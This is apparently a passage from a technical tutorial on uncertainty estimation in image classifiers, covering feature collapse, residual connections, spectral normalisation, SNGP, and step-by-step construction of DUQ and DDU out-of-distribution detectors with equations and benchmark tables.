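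In the toy problem, the features $f(x) = (x_1, 0.1x_2)$ satisfy the constraint with $K_L = 0.1$ and $K_U = 1$. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 100 apart in feature space. Nearly all training points have a second feature between −0.3 and 0.3, so a distance or density score would easily identify (1, 1000) as unusual.

For images, the constraint's effect depends on how distance between inputs is measured. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 0.1 moves it by $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5. Changing all 192 values in an 8 by 8 patch by 0.3 moves it by only about 4.2, even though that patch might contain the only unfamiliar object in the picture. With pixel distances, the constraint therefore preserves harmless differences as strongly as important ones.

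### Why residual connections help

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes $h(x) = x + g(x)$, where $g$ stands for a few ordinary layers. ResNets consist mainly of such blocks. Suppose $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that it never multiplies a distance by more than $L$, and suppose $L$ is below 1. For two inputs,

$$h(x) - h(x') = (x - x') + \big(g(x) - g(x')\big)$$

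The second term is at most $L$ times as long as the first. If it points the same way, it can lengthen the total by that amount, and if it points the opposite way, it can shorten it by that amount:

$$(1-L)\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1+L)\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The limits of successive blocks multiply, so $n$ blocks give $K_L = (1-L)^n$ and $K_U = (1+L)^n$. With $L = 0.5$, one block can at most halve a distance or increase it by half. Four blocks can change it by a factor between $0.5^4 = 0.0625$ and $1.5^4 \approx 5.06$, so two images that start 8 apart end up between 0.5 and 40.5 apart. With twelve blocks, the factor lies between about 0.0002 and 130. Distinct inputs remain distinct, but the bounds on the distance between them become very loose as the network gets deeper.

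The block needs both the added $x$ and $L < 1$ to keep different inputs apart. Without the added $x$, the block would compute only $g$, which could be constant and give every input the same output. With the added $x$ but $L = 1$, the layers could learn $g(x) = -x$, which makes the output zero for every input.

### Gradient penalties

Van Amersfoort and colleagues train DUQ with a loss that encourages sensitivity to changes in the input. The gradient of an output with respect to the input gives the rate at which the output changes with each pixel value, and its length is the steepest local slope. A two-sided gradient penalty increases the loss when this slope is above or below 1, while a one-sided penalty does so only when it is above 1. They chose the two-sided penalty because the one-sided version did not produce the sensitivity they wanted.

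A steep slope in one direction does not prevent collapse in the others. In the toy problem, the output $x_1$ has the gradient (1, 0), whose length is exactly 1, so it incurs no penalty even though it ignores $x_2$. A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions, and the gradient of a single output is only one direction among them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their argument for the penalty speculative and say that collapse still seems mathematically possible, so they rely on experiments to support the penalty.

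The gradient penalty also makes training harder. Mukhoti and colleagues describe spectral normalisation as significantly faster and more stable, and mention that gradient penalties are known to be difficult to combine with residual connections.

### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation works on the weights instead of the loss. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, as *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines it, and this equals the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Computing it exactly after every training update would be slow, so implementations estimate it by power iteration:

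1. Start with a random vector $v$ of length 1.
2. Multiply $v$ by the weight matrix $W$ and then by its transpose, and rescale the result to length 1. This turns $v$ towards the direction that $W$ stretches most.
3. Take the length of $Wv$ as the estimate $\hat\sigma$ of the spectral norm.
4. If $\hat\sigma$ exceeds a chosen coefficient $c$, multiply $W$ by $c/\hat\sigma$.

Suppose $W$ stretches the horizontal direction by 3 and leaves the vertical direction unchanged, and $v$ starts halfway between them. The length of $Wv$ is 2.24 at the start, 2.98 after one round and 3.00 after two. With $c = 1.5$, the last step halves the weights. Training changes the weights only slightly at each update, so one round per update, starting from the previous $v$, usually keeps the estimate accurate.

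A ReLU never increases a distance, so the Lipschitz constant of $g$ is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. If $g$ has two layers and $c = 0.7$, then $L$ is at most 0.49 and the residual block satisfies both limits. The lower limit depends on the residual connection, because spectral normalisation by itself can only reduce the distances between a layer's outputs.

### SNGP: a distance-aware output layer

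*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) combined spectral normalisation with an output layer that responds to distance. The result is SNGP, short for spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction, small near the training points and larger away from them. An exact one is too expensive for a large training set, so SNGP approximates it:

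1. It multiplies the feature vector by a matrix of random weights, adds random offsets and takes the cosine of each result. This gives a new list of numbers, $\phi(x)$. The random weights and offsets never change.
2. It computes each logit as a weighted sum of the entries of $\phi(x)$, with weights that it learns in the usual way.
3. It builds up a matrix that records which directions of $\phi$ the training images cover. The inverse of this matrix, $\Sigma$, gives the variance $\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$, which is large for an input in a direction that few training images share.
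4. It uses the variance to soften the class probabilities.

For example, a large variance might halve the logits 4, 2 and 0, which raises the entropy from 0.441 to 0.832. The method takes one pass through the network and adds little computation. If the earlier layers map two different inputs to the same features, both get the same variance, so SNGP also normalises the hidden weights.

A longer account of the method, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), describes the aim as a simple baseline that adds distance awareness with few changes to training, not a better approximation of a Gaussian process. It applies the design to residual networks and transformers. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* proposes a similar method, DUE, which keeps the constraint but approximates the Gaussian process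 with learned reference points.

Mukhoti and colleagues suspected that detecting unfamiliar inputs depended mostly on the constrained features and that the special output layer was unnecessary. To test this, they developed DDU, which keeps an ordinary softmax layer, adds spectral normalisation, and estimates the density of the features after training.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The lower limit derived above requires $L$ to be below 1, but researchers choose larger coefficients. Mukhoti and colleagues set theirs to 3 by cross-validation, which allows one layer to triple a distance. With $L = 3$, the lower limit is $1 - 3 = -2$, which guarantees nothing because distances are never negative. If $g$ has two such layers, $L$ can reach 9. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) tuned the coefficient on validation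 data for two other single-network methods and arrived at 4 and 5.

A whole image classifier cannot have a lower limit above zero, even with a coefficient of 0.5. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, and Wide-ResNet-28-10, the network in many of these experiments, maps these to only 640 features. No continuous map from 3,072 dimensions to 640 can keep all inputs distinct. A linear map, for example, must ignore at least 2,432 independent directions of change. The derivation for residual blocks avoids this problem by assuming that a block's input and output have the same size, which is not true where the network shrinks the image.

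Where an ordinary ResNet reduces the resolution of its feature maps, the shortcut reads only the top-left pixel of each 2 by 2 patch. Mukhoti and colleagues used the average of the patch instead. They also used leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by 0.01 rather than setting them to zero, so differences between negative numbers shrink but remain. Averaging still discards some detail, since a 2 by 2 checkerboard of zeros and ones has the same average as four pixels of 0.5.

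A weaker result may explain why the method can work anyway. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) shows that, under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distances in the low-frequency part of an image, which is roughly what remains after blurring. On natural datasets this appeared to hold even with a coefficient above 1, which the proof does not cover. The result also does not cover fine detail such as the checkerboard. But much of what distinguishes a house number from a lorry survives blurring, so a network could lose much of the detail and still keep the two apart.

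### What normalisation added to DDU

Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether real networks keep familiar and unfamiliar photographs apart. They trained two kinds of network with and without spectral normalisation: Wide-ResNet-28-10, which has residual connections, and VGG-16, an older design that has none. The table gives the AUROC of the density score, averaged over 25 runs.

| Network and training data | Unfamiliar images | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
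|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.866 | 0.864 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.868 | 0.866 |
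| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.743 | 0.741 |

Normalisation helped the Wide-ResNet in four of five comparisons, but only the gain of 0.050 on Tiny-ImageNet was large. It raised the density score from below the same network's softmax entropy score (0.781 against 0.815 without normalisation) to slightly above it (0.831 against 0.826 with normalisation). On VGG-16, normalisation made almost no difference.

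Normalisation had its largest effect in these experiments on softmax entropy. For the Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, softmax entropy's AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.774 to 0.854, while the density score's did not change. Softmax entropy does not measure distance from the training data, so preserving distances does not obviously explain the improvement. Normalisation may also have changed how confident the network was on unfamiliar images.

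Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that residual connections may matter more than normalisation, because the density score was much better on the Wide-ResNet than on VGG-16. The comparison gives this some support, but the two networks differ in more than their connections. The Wide-ResNet was also more accurate (96.0% against 93.6% on CIFAR-10, and 80.3% against 73.5% on CIFAR-100), so its better density score may be due to better learned features.

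The experiment with ambiguous digits has the same weakness. The density score separated the digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.714 for LeNet (a small early convolutional network), 0.890 for VGG-16 and 0.999 for a ResNet-18 with normalisation. The ResNet's density histograms did not overlap, which rules out collapse between the digits and the clothing in the test, because images with the same features would have the same density. The histograms for the other two networks did overlap, but this is weaker evidence, because different feature vectors can also have the same density.

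In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) later ran a similar test and found a smaller gap. When they used density to separate the ambiguous digits alone from the clothing, the AUROC was 0.798 for LeNet, 0.973 for VGG-16 and 0.999 for ResNet-18. The VGG-16 result shows that a network without residual connections can keep these two kinds of image well apart.

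### Removing the connections from one network

A fairer test changes only the residual connections. Mukhoti and colleagues ran a small one on two-dimensional points that formed two interlocking crescents. A four-layer network with residual connections and normalisation gave high density only near the data, but a similar network without the residual connections did not.

On image tasks, Charpentier and colleagues compared a ResNet without its residual connections, an ordinary ResNet, and an ordinary ResNet with spectral normalisation added. They trained each with two uncertainty methods, DUE and NatPN. NatPN learns a density estimate of the features together with the classifier. They credit the residual connections with most of the protection against feature collapse. Spectral normalisation improved detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but did not significantly improve it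 on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of medical images.

Normalisation also made the classifiers less accurate on shifted images. Charpentier and colleagues illustrate why with a network trained on grey digits and tested on coloured ones. If the constraint forces the network to represent colour, a change of colour can make it mislabel digits. Colour is irrelevant to the label in this task, so a network that ignores it classifies better. The same sensitivity that makes the change easier to detect can therefore make the classifier more likely to fail on it.

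A small experiment with points on a plane helps explain the large coefficients. Two clusters, one per class, had the same average height, so the network could separate them by horizontal position alone. With a high coefficient, the normalised network behaved like one with residual connections and no normalisation. A coefficient of 4 or 5 may therefore work well partly because it rarely restricts the weights.

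Charpentier and colleagues also tried to prevent collapse by requiring the network to reconstruct its input from its features, which should discourage it from discarding information. In the experiment with two-dimensional inputs, the network still collapsed both dimensions into one. Reconstruction did not improve detection on CIFAR images either, and the reconstructed images lacked detail.

### Changing the coefficient

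Steger and colleagues trained some ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without normalisation, others with a coefficient of 3, and others with a coefficient of 7. They compared several scores on these same networks. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Score and unfamiliar images | No normalisation | Coefficient 3 | Coefficient 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDU, SVHN | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| DDU, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
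| DDU, textures | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.957 |
| SNGP, SVHN | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.863 |
| SNGP, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.839 | 0.880 | 0.839 |
| SNGP, textures | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.982 |

Spectral normalisation hardly changed DDU's results, apart from a gain of about 0.01 on SVHN. Steger and colleagues therefore argue that users can compute uncertainty scores on ready-made residual networks trained without it. SNGP was much more sensitive. A coefficient of 3 improved its results on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet but worsened them on textures. With a coefficient of 7, it performed almost as it did without normalisation, perhaps because few layers stretched distances by more than a factor of 7 in the first place.

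Normalisation did not make DDU reliable either. When Steger and colleagues trained normalised Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-100, DDU had an AUROC of 0.707 on SVHN and 0.541 on Tiny-ImageNet. Mukhoti and colleagues had measured much higher values even without normalisation, using networks that were about equally accurate. Some other detail of training must have had a larger effect than normalisation.

Spectral normalisation can help a network without residual connections. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) combines a density score like DDU's with a different kind of output layer on VGG-16, and reports that normalisation improved the method overall. The paper proves that its uncertainty score reflects distances between inputs, but the proof assumes residual blocks, which VGG-16 lacks. The gain must have another cause, such as smoother features that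 a simple density can describe more easily.

### Larger networks, more data and pretrained transformers

The choice of network and pretraining data can matter more than the constraint. Charpentier and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 and averaged the AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets. Without pretraining, NatPN's epistemic score reached 0.858 and DUE's reached 0.800. Pretraining on ImageNet raised these to 0.891 and 0.902. Pretraining on only a tenth of CIFAR-100 gave 0.785 and 0.724, which is worse than no pretraining, so pretraining helps only with enough good data.

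These averages need some care because all the ResNets perfectly detected one of the five datasets, which consisted of SVHN images with every pixel value multiplied by 255. ImageNet also covers many kinds of object that CIFAR-100 lacks, so some of the "unfamiliar" images may have resembled the pretraining images. On photographs of celebrities' faces, ImageNet pretraining lowered NatPN's AUROC from 0.762 to 0.648.

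NatPN's mean AUROC rose from 0.818 with ResNet-18 to 0.891 with ResNet-50 and 0.902 with Swin, a vision transformer. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, and their blocks also have residual connections. DUE did not improve with Swin, scoring 0.899 compared with 0.902 for ResNet-50. Oddly, Swin was the only network that did not detect the multiplied SVHN images perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.933 for NatPN.

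Later work on pretrained transformers found that an unfamiliar image can score as familiar even when its feature vector differs from those of the training images, which feature collapse does not explain. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) studies a score that measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the training features. In one test, the researchers shortened the feature vectors of unfamiliar images to half their original length, and every image scored as familiar. The same happened when they shrank the vectors to zero.

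*Mahalanobis++* found that natural images from classes outside ImageNet tended to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, although Pearce and colleagues expected unfamiliar images to have shorter ones. Vector length was therefore an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length improved detection for most of the models. This rescaling takes one line of code and no retraining, whereas spectral normalisation has to be part of training.

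The benefit of rescaling features depends on how the model was trained. *Mahalanobis++* compared four transformers with the same architecture, ViT-B/16, and found that their feature lengths were distributed differently. Models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection and fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes, with a particular recipe of augmentation and regularisation, already did well without rescaling.

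A model's accuracy does not reliably predict how well it will detect shift. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 trained versions of ResNet-50 and four of ViT-B/16. The ViT-B/16 models classified familiar images more accurately but were no better at detecting unfamiliar ones. All 60 networks have residual connections, so a user could not choose between them on that basis and would have to measure detection directly, on images from a plausible shift.

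## Building a DUQ detector

DUQ replaces the softmax with one centroid, or centre point, per class. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest centroid. If every centroid is far away, the image probably belongs to none of the classes.

DUQ is based on an RBF network. Researchers combined such networks with convolutional layers in the late 1990s but soon went back to the softmax, because the centroids were unstable and the gradients became too small to learn from. Van Amersfoort and colleagues changed the loss and how the centroids move. In 2020 they reported the first RBF networks with about the same accuracy as softmax classifiers on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

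### From an image to a kernel value

The feature extractor is an ordinary network, such as a ResNet, without its softmax layer. It turns the image into a feature vector $f(x)$ of $d$ numbers. For each class $c$, DUQ multiplies this vector by a learned matrix $W_c$, which gives $n$ numbers, and compares them with the $n$ numbers of the centroid $e_c$. The result is a kernel value between 0 and 1:

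$$K_c = \exp\left[-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The numerator is the mean squared distance to the centroid. The length scale $\sigma$ sets how quickly the kernel value falls as that distance grows. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, then $2\sigma^2$ is 0.02, and a mean squared distance of 0.01 gives a kernel value of $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61.

| Mean squared distance | Kernel value, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Kernel value, $\sigma = 0.3$ |
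|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

The separate matrices let DUQ ignore different features for each class. For example, colour may be useful for recognising a bird but irrelevant to recognising a lorry, so the lorry matrix can discard colour while the shared feature vector keeps it. This reduces the pressure towards feature collapse. But the matrices add many weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, $d$ and $n$ were both 512, so the ten matrices held about 2.6 million weights, compared with about 5,000 in an ordinary final layer. At the same dimensions, a hundred classes would need 26 million.

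DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value and uses that value as the score, which is low for unfamiliar images. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) subtracts it from 1, so a higher score means more uncertainty. An image with kernel values of 0.14, 0.01 and 0.01 would then score 0.86. The paper also prints the kernel with an unsquared distance, which is a different function, so an implementation should follow the 2020 formula.

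### The loss

DUQ treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The loss adds up the binary cross-entropies, with $y_c = 1$ for the correct class and 0 for the others:

$$L = -\sum_c \big[\,y_c \log K_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-K_c)\,\big]$$

Suppose an image has kernel values of 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01. If the first class is correct, the three loss terms are 0.50, 0.15 and 0.01, and the loss is 0.66. If the second class is correct, the loss is 2.94, because the image is too far from the centroid of its own class and too close to a wrong one.

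The logarithm cancels the exponential in the term for the correct class, leaving the mean squared distance divided by $2\sigma^2$, so the gradient towards the correct centroid gets stronger with distance. Without the logarithm, the loss would be almost flat far from the centroid, and an image there would get almost no gradient to bring it back.

### Moving the centroids

Gradient descent trains the feature extractor and the matrices. The centroids follow the training images as a moving average instead. After each batch, DUQ updates a running count $N_c$ and a running sum $m_c$ from the batch's images of class $c$, written $B_c$, and divides one by the other:

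$$N_c \leftarrow \gamma N_c + (1-\gamma)\,|B_c|$$

$$m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_{x \in B_c} W_c f(x)$$

$$e_c = \frac{m_c}{N_c}$$

The momentum $\gamma$ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. If a class appears equally often in every batch, then with a momentum of 0.999, each batch moves the class's centroid a thousandth of the way towards the average of the new images. It takes about 690 batches for new images to account for half of the centroid, or about 69 with a momentum of 0.99.

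The loss also pushes images away from the centroids of other classes. On its own, this would drive the centroids further apart with every batch, so van Amersfoort and colleagues add weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to let them settle.

### The gradient penalty

Nothing so far controls where unfamiliar images land, so DUQ adds a penalty against feature collapse. It applies to the gradient of the summed kernel values with respect to the input pixels:

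$$\lambda\left[\,\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \Big\rVert^2 - 1\right]^2$$

The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1. It equals $\lambda$ when the gradient is zero, $0.56\lambda$ at a length of 0.5 and $9\lambda$ at a length of 2. The kernel is flat at its peak, so an image exactly on its centroid has a penalty of almost $\lambda$. The penalty therefore conflicts with the classification loss, which pulls images onto their centroids, and this may be one reason accuracy falls as $\lambda$ rises.

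DUQ penalises the gradient of the summed kernel values, although van Amersfoort and colleagues expected that it might be better to penalise the gradient of the feature vector or of each kernel value. Those gradients take a lot of computation to calculate exactly, and random estimates of them worked on two-dimensional points but were too noisy on larger datasets. The researchers also tried feature extractors made of invertible layers, which cannot lose information. These also did well on the two-dimensional points, but on images the researchers could not make them both accurate and good at detection.

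### Choosing the length scale and the penalty weight

The first step is to choose the length scale $\sigma$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0, tried values of $\sigma$ up to 1, and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, which was 0.1 for both FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The length scale affects which features the network learns. Changing it after training would not alter the order of the scores, because the nearest centroid would still have the largest kernel value.

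For the networks trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the researchers chose $\lambda$ using a third dataset, NotMNIST, which contains pictures of letters. They could not use accuracy to choose it because the penalty tends to lower accuracy, and tuning on the unfamiliar test images would have given DUQ an unfair advantage. Each result is an average of five runs.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Accuracy on FashionMNIST | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
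|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

Van Amersfoort and colleagues consider the method reasonable because a weight of 0.05 was best on both unfamiliar datasets, but this is weak evidence. On NotMNIST, weights of 0.05 and 0.5 had the same AUROC to three decimals, yet on MNIST 0.05 was the best of the seven weights and 0.5 was the worst. The NotMNIST results also varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.019, larger than any difference between weights on that dataset.

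For CIFAR-10, they chose $\lambda$ without any unfamiliar images. For each candidate value, they measured how well the score separated right from wrong answers on 10,000 validation images, and they kept the value with the best AUROC. They prefer this method because nobody has sample images of a new disease or of a traffic situation that has never occurred. The method assumes that the $\lambda$ that best separates right from wrong answers on familiar images is also good for detecting unfamiliar ones. This held for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but it may fail elsewhere because the two tasks are different.

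A stronger penalty can also make the score worse. Postels and colleagues trained small DUQ networks on MNIST with various penalty weights, then rotated the test digits by up to 180° in steps of 20°. The score ranked errors less well as the penalty increased, with a correlation of −0.83.

The main settings from the 2020 experiments give a starting point for a new detector.

| Setting | Two moons | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
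|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | Three layers of 20 units | Three convolutional layers and one dense layer | ResNet-18 |
| Centroid size $n$ | 10 | 256 | 512 |
| Length scale $\sigma$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Momentum $\gamma$ | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Passes through the training data | 30 | 30 | 75 |

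The paper gives two learning-rate schedules for CIFAR-10. The schedule in the main text divides the rate by 5 after 25 and 50 passes, while the one in the appendix divides it by 10 every 25 passes. It makes sense to try both when repeating the experiment.

### Two moons

The two-moons dataset consists of points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one per class. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ and a deep ensemble on 1,000 such points and mapped each model's uncertainty across the plane. DUQ's uncertainty was low on the crescents and high everywhere else, including the gap between them. The ensemble's uncertainty was high only along a diagonal line between the classes and remained low far from the data.

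The ensemble failed because, on such simple data, its members all learned nearly the same decision boundary, even though they had different random starts and were trained without weight decay to encourage variety. Without the penalty, DUQ also made confident predictions far from the data, and a one-sided penalty, which only limits steep slopes, did not help.

The maps illustrate how DUQ should behave, but they are poor evidence of how the methods behave on photographs, because an ensemble's members can differ in more ways on images than on points in a plane. The researchers also found that the map looked right only for length scales between 0.05 and 0.5. Tuning on validation accuracy would not have identified that range, since the length scale had little effect on accuracy here.

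### FashionMNIST against MNIST

The next experiment trained DUQ on pictures of clothing and tested whether it could distinguish them from handwritten digits. For a fair comparison, the single softmax network and the ensemble members had the same architecture as DUQ apart from the final layer.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.843 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.861 |
| DUQ | 0.955 |

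DUQ beat the ensemble by a large margin, and nearly all of that margin comes from the kernel output. DUQ reached 0.948 without a penalty, and adding the penalty raised this by only 0.007, about one standard deviation. One method did better, with 0.994, but it relies on generative models, which model the images themselves and take more compute to train.

During the test, batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, must use averages stored from the training data. If it uses averages from the test batch instead, a batch made up entirely of digits is easy to spot because its averages are unusual, but in practice unfamiliar images rarely arrive in whole batches. The unfamiliar images must also go through the same pixel scaling as the training images.

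Van Amersfoort and colleagues then mixed the two test sets, withheld the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every prediction for a digit as wrong. DUQ did better than the ensemble, even though the ensemble was more accurate on the clothing images (93.6% against 92.4%).

### CIFAR-10 against SVHN

The advantage over ensembles disappeared on colour photographs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers.

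| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ without penalty | 0.861 | 94.2% |
| Single softmax network | 0.906 | 94.1% |
| DUQ with penalty ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 0.927 | 93.2% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.933 | 95.2% |

DUQ with the penalty and the ensemble of five performed about equally well, since the difference of 0.006 is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. Larger ensembles improved little, scoring 0.941 with ten networks and 0.942 with fifteen. When the researchers mixed the two test sets and withheld uncertain images, DUQ and the ensemble of five again performed similarly.

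Without the penalty, DUQ was worse than a single softmax network, so a distance-based output is not enough by itself. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that photographs of one class vary so much that training strongly pushes the network to map them all to the centroid, discarding the differences between them. Pictures of clothing vary less, which would explain why the penalty hardly mattered for them. The penalty reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by one percentage point.

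With the penalty, most CIFAR-10 images had kernel values close to 1, while SVHN images were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. Some SVHN images were therefore close to a centroid, and no threshold could flag them without also flagging many CIFAR-10 images.

### Ambiguous images look unfamiliar

DUQ uses one score for both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose half the digits of a certain shape have the label 3 and half have the label 8. The average loss for class 3 is $-\tfrac12\log K - \tfrac12\log(1-K)$, where $K$ is the kernel value for that class, and it is lowest at $K = 0.5$. The same is true for class 8, so a perfectly trained DUQ would give this familiar shape a score of 0.5. An unfamiliar image gets the same score if its kernel value is 0.5 for one class and 0 for the rest.

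In this ideal case the kernel values sum to 1 for the ambiguous digit and 0.5 for the unfamiliar image, so the sum would distinguish them, but DUQ's score uses only the largest value. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed the effect with two overlapping clusters of points, where uncertainty rose in the overlap even though it contained many training points. They had no formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty and left this to future work.

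How much it matters whether a flagged image is ambiguous or unfamiliar depends on how the image will be used. If a person checks it, both kinds deserve equal attention. But if flagged images are used to choose new classes to add to the training data, ambiguous ones waste effort. CIFAR-10 has some ambiguous images because certain cats and dogs look alike at 32 by 32 pixels.

Gillis and Trappenberg point out another limit. Like other single-network methods, DUQ cannot represent several distinct explanations that fit the training data equally well, as the members of an ensemble can.

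### Where training fails

DUQ has been hard to train on datasets with many classes. Postels and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, but it was less accurate than an ordinary softmax network (86.0% against 88.2%). It did not converge on CIFAR-100, and it also failed when they tried to use it to label every pixel of street scenes. They attribute this to the centroids, which become noisy when there are 100 classes with few images in each. In a batch of 128, a class appears about 13 times on CIFAR-10 but only about once on CIFAR-100.

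A shortage of images per class is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The street scenes had about 20 classes, and every image contains thousands of labelled pixels, although neighbouring pixels are so similar that they add little information. Hofman and colleagues also trained DUQ on much smaller samples of CIFAR-10 to test active learning, in which people use the classifier's uncertainty to choose which images to label next. Each run began with 1,000 labelled images, about 100 per class, and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. DUQ came close to the ensembles in this test, even though each run started with fewer images per class than the 500 in CIFAR-100's training set. This suggests that the number of classes causes more trouble than the number of images in each.

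Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, had the same difficulty with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but blame the gradient penalty. They got DUQ to train on both datasets in three steps:

1. They replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation.
2. They started from a feature extractor that had already been trained, and fitted DUQ's output layer to it.
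3. After careful tuning of the length scale, momentum and learning rate, they also managed to train the whole network together, which improved detection in all their experiments.

This shows that DUQ can work with 100 or even 1,000 classes, but it doesn't show which cause led to the failures. Kotelevskii and colleagues changed the penalty, the starting point and the tuning, and a good starting point could also have steadied the centroids. An experiment that changed only the gradient penalty or only the centroid updates would help separate the explanations.

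Training remained unstable even after these changes. Over three networks trained on CIFAR-100, DUQ and DDU had similar average AUROCs for detecting SVHN, but the standard deviation was 0.063 for DUQ and 0.016 for DDU. A user with many classes should therefore train DUQ several times and test each network separately, which offsets some of the compute saved over an ensemble.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues could only speculate about why DUQ's gradient penalty works, and later methods have replaced it. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) keeps DUQ's centroids and kernel but replaces the penalty with a feature extractor that is bi-Lipschitz by construction. DUE, from *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, drops both the penalty and the centroids. Van Amersfoort and Smith worked on both DUQ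 and DUE.

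## Building a DDU detector

DDU leaves the classifier almost unchanged. After training, the user fits a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with a centre and a spread, to the training images' features for each class. DDU treats an image as unfamiliar if its features fall where every Gaussian has low density. It therefore needs none of DUQ's kernels, moving centroids or gradient penalties, and it keeps the softmax layer, whose output can still indicate ambiguity.

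### From a trained network to a density

The procedure of Mukhoti and colleagues has five steps:

1. Build a residual network with average pooling on the shortcuts that reduce resolution, in place of the usual strided convolution, and with leaky ReLUs in place of ordinary ones.
2. Train it with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and apply spectral normalisation throughout.
3. Run every training image through the finished network once and store its feature vector $z = f(x)$.
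4. For each class $c$ with $n_c$ of the $N$ training images, compute the mean $\mu_c$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ and the class's share of the data, $\pi_c = n_c/N$.
5. Score a new image by the negative logarithm of its density under the mixture of all the Gaussians.

The covariance matrix records how widely each feature varies within the class and which features vary together:

$$\Sigma_c = \frac{1}{n_c - 1}\sum_{i \in c}(z_i - \mu_c)(z_i - \mu_c)^\top$$

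The mixture density is $q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, q(z \mid c)$, where each class contributes

$$\log q(z \mid c) = -\tfrac12\Big[(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c) + \log\det\Sigma_c + d\log 2\pi\Big]$$

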